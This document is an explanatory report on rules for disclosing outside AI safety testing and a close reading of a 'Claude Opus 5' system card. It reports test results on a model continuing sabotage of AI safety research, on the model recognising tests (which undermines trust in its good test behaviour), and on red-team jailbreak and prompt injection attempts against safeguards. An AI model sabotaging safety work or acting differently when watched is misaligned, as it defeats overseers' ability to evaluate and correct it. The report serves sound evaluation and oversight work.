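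The AI Office may also learn of changes that readers of a card miss. A signatory must update its report if it has reason to believe that new developments have seriously weakened its case for the model's safety. The UK AI Security Institute's second set of results for Astra might be such a development, depending on how much OpenAI's safety case relied on the first.

### Outside testing after release

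The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has a separate measure for models already on the market. Developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its chain of thought, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. They must also publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. The exception for similarly safe models also applies to this measure.

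This measure goes some way towards the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed. The developer may not sue evaluators or cut off their access because of their tests or what they publish, provided the evaluators do not, for example, deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's private data or threaten the company with their findings. Unlike an ordinary safe harbour, the measure also gives researchers material that paying customers never receive, though the developer still decides which researchers get access.

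The developer cannot delay or block publication of a finding for more than 30 business days after learning of it. It can hold a finding back longer only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the danger. OpenAI's published contract excerpts are much stricter about unreleased checkpoints.

The six-week limit applies to released models. The code sets no similar limit for evaluators who work before release, the group that system cards usually credit. In principle, these evaluators control whether to publish their findings, but they may also have promised to protect confidential information. The code does not specify which takes priority when a finding is itself confidential.

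### Pledges and the White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to host embedded third-party evaluators, who work inside the company. None of these rules requires this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the practice in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to it without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would do the same.

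Embedding outside evaluators in a company could give them more access than any of the laws. They could also find out whether outside findings had any influence by asking staff how they handled a warning. Embedding does less to make evaluators independent, because a company that invites them in can also choose them. The most important terms are therefore who selects the evaluators, how long they stay, and whether they can publish without approval, as METR could after its assessment in early 2026.

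On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An external auditor of internal controls would do much the same job as the auditor in Illinois and would not necessarily test any model. Citing the accord in a system card therefore does not show that an outsider examined the model the card describes.

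### Reporting standards

Researchers have also written standards that are more specific than the state laws but have no legal force. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores developers on what they disclose. The center's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the December 2025 edition, covers the models o3 and o4‑mini. Three of the indicators deal directly with outside testing.

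| Indicator | What earns the point | OpenAI's result |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized access | Numbers of academic, industry, non-profit and government users with special access | No point: the list might be incomplete |
| Outside evaluation before release | Names of evaluators, terms of the work and any payments | No point: no terms or payments |
| Parties contracted to evaluate risks | Numbers of all such parties, by type | One point |

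The middle indicator is the most useful for judging independence. OpenAI had named the US and UK government institutes, described the subjects they tested, and given outside assessors early checkpoints and final release candidates. That was not enough, because readers could not tell who controlled the results or whether any payment was made.

Stanford's three-sentence model answer names METR as the evaluator. It says that METR controls the release and content of its results but must show them to the developer first, and that neither paid the other. OpenAI could have written something similar for each of its testers without revealing anything about how to attack a model.

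OpenAI's point for the third indicator looks generous. Stanford's reviewers credited OpenAI with disclosing two contracted parties and quoted a passage about the two government institutes. In their notes on the previous indicator, they also mention METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, for a total of at least five organizations. The reviewers had withheld the point for specialized access because they couldn't tell whether two organizations were the full list, and the same doubt seems to apply here.

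The index scores developers on disclosure, so one that says no outsider evaluated its model before release earns the same point as one that names its evaluators and publishes every contract term. That is reasonable for a measure of transparency, but a high score isn't evidence that a model was well tested.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers. Developers who follow it explain what each test measures, how they ran it, including which version of the model they used, and how the results affected their conclusions. A report on an outside test that followed this standard would reveal much more about the evidence than about the tester. AEF‑1, from a group of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, by contrast sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in third-party evaluations, so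 it is mostly about whether the testers could do their work properly.

### Which questions each rule would answer

The last table assumes a developer follows each rule fully but publishes nothing extra. "In outline" means a reader would get a general statement without enough detail to check it.

| Rule or standard | Scope | Access | Influence | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | In outline, for catastrophic risks | No | No | No |
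| Illinois SB 315 | In outline, for catastrophic risks | No | No | Only for the auditor |
| EU code: report to the AI Office | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU code: public summary | In outline | No | No | No |
| Transparency Index | No | In outline: who had special access | No | Yes: terms and payments |
| STREAM | Yes, for chemical and biological tests | In part: the version tested | In part | No |
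| AEF‑1 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The public disclosure rules are weakest on outside testers' influence. A developer could comply with the California and New York laws, score well on the Transparency Index and meet the EU's requirements for a public summary without revealing whether an outside tester had advised against the release. The EU's AI Office could find out, but only for models from companies that follow the code. Everyone else would have to rely on the developer to volunteer the information, as Anthropic did when it published Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4.

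## Reading one system card for evidence of independent testing

The laws now in force let developers keep most details of outside testing private, so a reader who wants to judge that testing still has to start with the system card. Eight questions bring out most of what a card can show:

1. Who tested the model?
2. Which version did they test?
3. What did they test?
4. What access did they have, and for how long?
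5. What did they find, including failures?
6. What changed as a result?
7. Who paid, and who could edit the results?
8. Has the tester published its own account?

Answering these questions takes less than an hour, even for a very long card, because most of the text usually covers the developer's own tests. The reader starts with the contents page and any general statement about external testing, then searches the file for words such as "external", "third-party", "partnered", "contracted", "pilot" and "developed by", noting each outsider with a page number. The reader then separates those who tested the model from those who only supplied a test and, for each tester, marks every answer as stated, partly stated or not stated. The last ten minutes go to looking for the testers' own publications, which may fill gaps or contradict the developer.

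Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, is a good one to practise on. It has more than 190 pages and names over a dozen outside organizations, but its contents page lists no acknowledgments section. On page 11, Anthropic says that it ran most of the evaluations itself and that it describes outside testers' contributions in the relevant sections. It also says that results come from the final model with safeguards on, unless a section specifies otherwise. The outside safety tests are all exceptions, because Anthropic describes the version used in each as "earlier" or "pre-release".

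### Sorting the names by role

This table covers the chapters on safety and adds a few examples from the chapter on general ability.

| What the outsiders did | Who they were | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Tested the model or its safeguards for dangers | UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs, Gray Swan | 43–45, 50, 103–105 |
| Ran tests of general ability | Cognition, Harbor, Harvey | 149–152, 177 |
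| Graded the model's work | Dyno Therapeutics, unnamed mathematics experts | 18–25, 153 |
| Used early versions and gave feedback | Unnamed pilot users | 81–82 |
| Built or helped to build tests or tools that Anthropic used | SecureBio, Deloitte, Signature Science, Center for AI Safety, Mozilla, Irregular, academic researchers, Gray Swan, Redwood Research, EquiStamp | 16, 39–42, 72–76, 118 |

Only four of these organizations themselves tested Opus 5 for dangers. Gray Swan appears twice because it attacked the model's safeguards under contract and also supplied attack material and software. Anthropic also mentions crowd workers who do adversarial testing (p. 10), but describes this as part of its general practice, not as work on Opus 5.

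A section's heading can mislead readers about who ran the tests. Under "External Red Teaming" (p. 72), Anthropic reports results from a benchmark of 1,130 prompt injection attacks, which Anthropic itself ran on Opus 5. People in a Gray Swan competition had devised the attacks against other models. For earlier models, Anthropic had also published results from a live bug bounty in which outsiders attacked the latest model directly, but it was still setting one up for Opus 5 (p. 74).

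Outside tests of general ability show why it matters who ran a test. On FrontierBench, a set of difficult engineering and science tasks, Harbor measured 43.3 per cent and Anthropic 44.4 per cent. On a benchmark of legal work, Anthropic measured 23.6 per cent on the public tasks, while Harvey, the company that created the benchmark, measured 11.7 per cent on tasks it had held back. A task counts only if the model meets every criterion, and the average share of criteria met was almost the same in both sets, at about 94 per cent. The held-back tasks may have been harder to complete perfectly, so the gap doesn't show that Anthropic inflated its score. But a reader who saw only the higher figure would expect about twice as many flawless pieces of work as Harvey found.

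### The eight answers for Claude Opus 5

The next table applies the questions to the four organizations that tested for dangers, and to Dyno. AISI has two columns because it ran separate tests for cyberattacks and for misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what the model's developer or users intend.

| Question | AISI, cyberattacks | AISI, misalignment | Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan | Dyno Therapeutics |
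|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tested? | Stated (p. 43) | Stated (p. 103) | Stated (p. 50) | Stated (pp. 18–19) |
| Which version? | Partly: an earlier one (p. 43) | Partly: a pre-release one (pp. 103–104) | Partly: an earlier one (p. 49) | Partly: several, with the best score reported (p. 15) |
| What was tested? | Stated (pp. 43–45) | Stated (pp. 104–105) | Partly: types of task (pp. 49–50) | Stated (pp. 18–24) |
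| What access, and for how long? | Partly: computing limit (p. 43) | Partly: access but not time (p. 104) | Partly: hours or attempts (p. 50) | Partly: the model's limits, not Dyno's time (pp. 19, 24) |
| What was found? | Stated (pp. 43–45) | Stated (pp. 104–105) | Partly: a short summary (p. 50) | Stated (pp. 20–25) |
| What changed? | Not stated (pp. 43–45) | Not stated (pp. 103–105) | Not stated (pp. 49–50) | Partly: results supported the choice of safeguards (pp. 25–26) |
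| Who paid and who could edit? | Partly: printed word for word (p. 43) | Partly: printed word for word (p. 103) | Partly: "contracted" (p. 50) | Not stated (pp. 18–25) |
| Own account? | Partly: its own text in the card (pp. 43–45) | Partly: its own text in the card (pp. 104–105) | Not stated (p. 50) | Not stated (pp. 18–25) |

AISI's two sections are the most informative, because Anthropic reproduces the institute's findings word for word. OpenAI had only summarized AISI's work in the GPT‑6 Astra card. Anthropic also writes that AISI tested "at their discretion", which suggests that the institute chose the method. Readers still can't tell whether a company review changed the text before AISI finished it, or whether AISI sent Anthropic anything else.

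For the cyberattack tests, AISI used three "ranges", simulated networks that a model works through step by step. Opus 5 completed one, an office network called The Last Ones, in 8 of 10 attempts. It reached step 22 of 23 on a better-defended network called Doing Life, further than any model before it, and captured at most three of five targets in an industrial system called Cooling Tower. AISI concluded that Opus 5 can attack small, weakly secured company networks once it is inside. It cautioned that nobody was defending the simulated networks and that alarms had no consequences.

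Even here, AISI doesn't give the dates of its testing or the number of days it took, or mention whether Anthropic's cyber safeguards were on. Anthropic writes that it shared "an earlier snapshot", but on the same page AISI refers to "early checkpoints", so the results may come from more than one version of the model.

AISI disclosed more about its access in the misalignment tests. It could read the model's full chain of thought, and no outside safety filters were running. In one test, AISI gave Opus 5 a record of work in which the model appeared to have begun sabotaging AI safety research, and checked whether it would continue. Opus 5 actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 samples, or about 0.1 per cent, compared with 13.6 per cent for the earlier Claude Mythos 5. To make the tests more realistic, AISI used methods from joint research with Anthropic. That collaboration probably improved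 the tests, but it also means AISI did not develop them entirely independently of Anthropic.

Anthropic says less about the three contracted firms, but far more than OpenAI said about the four unnamed firms that tested Astra. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours attacking the cyber safeguards and completed one forbidden task, using a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none. Gray Swan's automated attacker failed in all 150 attempts at each task. If those attempts were independent, its true success rate on each task is probably below 2 per cent, by the same calculation as for Apollo's tests of Astra.

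According to these summaries, Trajectory Labs found no "new" universal jailbreak, which leaves open whether a known one still worked. 10a Labs also ran an automated attacker that "has yet to" succeed, so the test may have been unfinished when the card came out.

Dyno's part was narrower but well designed. Opus 5 had to predict the properties of unpublished genetic sequences and design new ones, and Dyno graded the designs by the same rubric it had used for 57 human specialists. Because Dyno held the answers, Anthropic could not have trained the model on them, even by accident. Dyno did not judge whether the model was safe to release.

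The row on changes is the weakest in the table. Anthropic says it tests safeguards to "find and patch jailbreaks" (p. 49), but doesn't connect any patch to an outsider's finding. The clearest account of a review that led to changes involves one of Anthropic's own models rather than an outside tester. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 compare a draft of the alignment chapter with its internal discussions (pp. 80–81). Mythos 5 pointed out two main shortfalls, including a lack of attention to how Opus 5 behaves when directing other AI agents, and the published review ends with a note that revisions followed.

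### Two rankings of the same model

In the summary on page 2, Anthropic writes that testing shows Opus 5's cyber abilities "fall short of Mythos 5". On page 43, AISI reports that Opus 5 "performed similarly to Mythos 5". Someone who read only the summary would miss this disagreement, because Anthropic lists AISI's tests there just before giving its own overall ranking.

Most of the difference could come from Anthropic and AISI measuring different skills. Anthropic mainly tested whether models could turn software flaws into working attacks. In its test on the Firefox browser, Opus 5 produced a full attack in 131 of 250 trials and Mythos 5 in 221. AISI's ranges depend more on finding a way through a network with known kinds of weakness, like outdated software and reused passwords. One model could be worse than another at building attacks but just as good at moving through a badly protected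 network.

This explanation doesn't account for all the results. Anthropic also ran a test from Irregular that, much like AISI's ranges, involves planning and carrying out a multi-stage operation. Opus 5 solved 33.7 per cent of it and Mythos 5 solved 47.0 per cent. In AISI's Doing Life range, Opus 5 had the best single attempt but completed fewer steps than Mythos 5 on average, while in AISI's Cooling Tower range it completed more on average.

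In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi also considered the model weaker in offensive cyber work, partly because Anthropic had avoided relevant training. Anthropic's ranking seems right for building attacks, but the card does not support applying it to every kind of cyberattack. This matters less in practice than it seems to, because Anthropic gave Opus 5 nearly the same cyber safeguards as Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model. The main exception is that Opus 5 is allowed to look for weaknesses in source code.

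### What AISI's other results add

The card gives no score for Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, on The Last Ones, although AISI calls its performance comparable. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes a May blog post in which AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to establish that Opus 5, with its higher score of 8 out of 10, is better than Mythos Preview. The approximate 95 per cent interval is 44 to 97 per cent for Opus 5 and 26 to 88 per cent for Mythos Preview, so AISI's word "comparable" is fair.

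Other reports can also seem to contradict the card. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that no model had completed Cooling Tower, but AISI states in the Opus 5 card that Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch was presumably describing results from before that test, since the May post calls the range "previously unsolved" and gives the same 3 out of 10 for the newer checkpoint. Without the dates and versions, a reader might think AISI or Anthropic had made a mistake.

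Digital Watch also reports that The Last Ones has 32 steps, and that AISI has a set of 95 shorter tasks covering skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws. On the hardest of these tasks, GPT‑5.5 averaged 71.4 per cent and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent. AISI's text in the Opus 5 card includes only the three ranges. Results on the shorter tasks would help settle the disagreement between the two rankings, because those tasks test skills closer to the ones Anthropic measured.

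### When the card is silent

"Not stated" means that the card doesn't say whether AISI ran the shorter tasks on Opus 5. AISI may have skipped them, or it may have run them and left them out. A reader needs other evidence to tell which.

METR's absence from one chapter raises the same problem. In its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic cited outside testing by METR that agreed with its own conclusion about automated AI research. The Opus 5 card's chapter on that subject (pp. 27–32) cites no outside test. METR may not have examined Opus 5, or its work may not have been ready. We can safely conclude only that Anthropic did not use an outside result to support that chapter.

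When a developer explicitly says that it did not do some testing, however, a reader can record that as a fact and examine the reason. Anthropic states on page 15 that it held no expert red-teaming sessions on chemical or biological risks and ran no trials with human participants. It considered the extra work unnecessary because Opus 5 was no more capable than Mythos 5 in this area. Yet on Anthropic's automated tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 or slightly better, scoring 0.59 against 0.56 on a set of virology questions with images.

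Anthropic relied on other evidence to rank Mythos 5 higher, and its example is a small protein-design experiment (pp. 26–27). Mythos 5 ran once and delivered all 30 designs requested. An early version of Opus 5 ran twice, delivering 17 unranked designs the first time and none the second. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not repeated the experiment at scale. Three runs are weak support for leaving out human experts, who might have learned whether a person could help Opus 5 get past these difficulties.

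Critics can also infer too much from what a system card omits. In *It was in the system card*, the anonymous blogger onyxdigital argues that AISI's measurements were accurate and public but "simply were not connected to any decision" about containing models during tests. The card supports only the weaker claim that Anthropic describes no such decision in AISI's section. Proving that nobody at the company acted on the findings would take internal records or testimony from staff.

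### When the name is well known

A respected name can cause the opposite mistake, leading readers to overestimate how much of the testing was independent. SecureBio helped develop all three tests that Anthropic used to assess help with known biological weapons (p. 16), but Anthropic ran them. Readers who know that SecureBio tested Astra might assume it also ran these tests on Opus 5. SecureBio's involvement is a reason to take the questions seriously, but it isn't evidence that an outsider checked how Anthropic ran or scored the tests.

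The same name can also refer to different tests. Anthropic and OpenAI both used Gray Swan's collections of prompt injection attacks to measure how often an attacker would succeed against GPT‑5.6 Sol within 15 attempts. Anthropic reported 20.0 per cent and OpenAI 27.0 per cent. The two companies used different sets of attacks and may have set up the model differently, so both figures can be correct. For the same reason, Opus 5's 2.0 per cent in Anthropic's card and Astra's 8.5 per cent in OpenAI's aren't directly comparable.

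Even a capable, publicly funded tester can produce results with serious limits. In AISI's test with paired real and simulated transcripts, Opus 5 told the two apart 95 per cent of the time. It mentioned that it might be in a test in only 9.8 per cent of AISI's main sabotage scenarios, but it may have recognized more of them without mentioning it. AISI writes that it therefore "cannot be confident" that the model's good behaviour in the tests represents its behaviour in real use.
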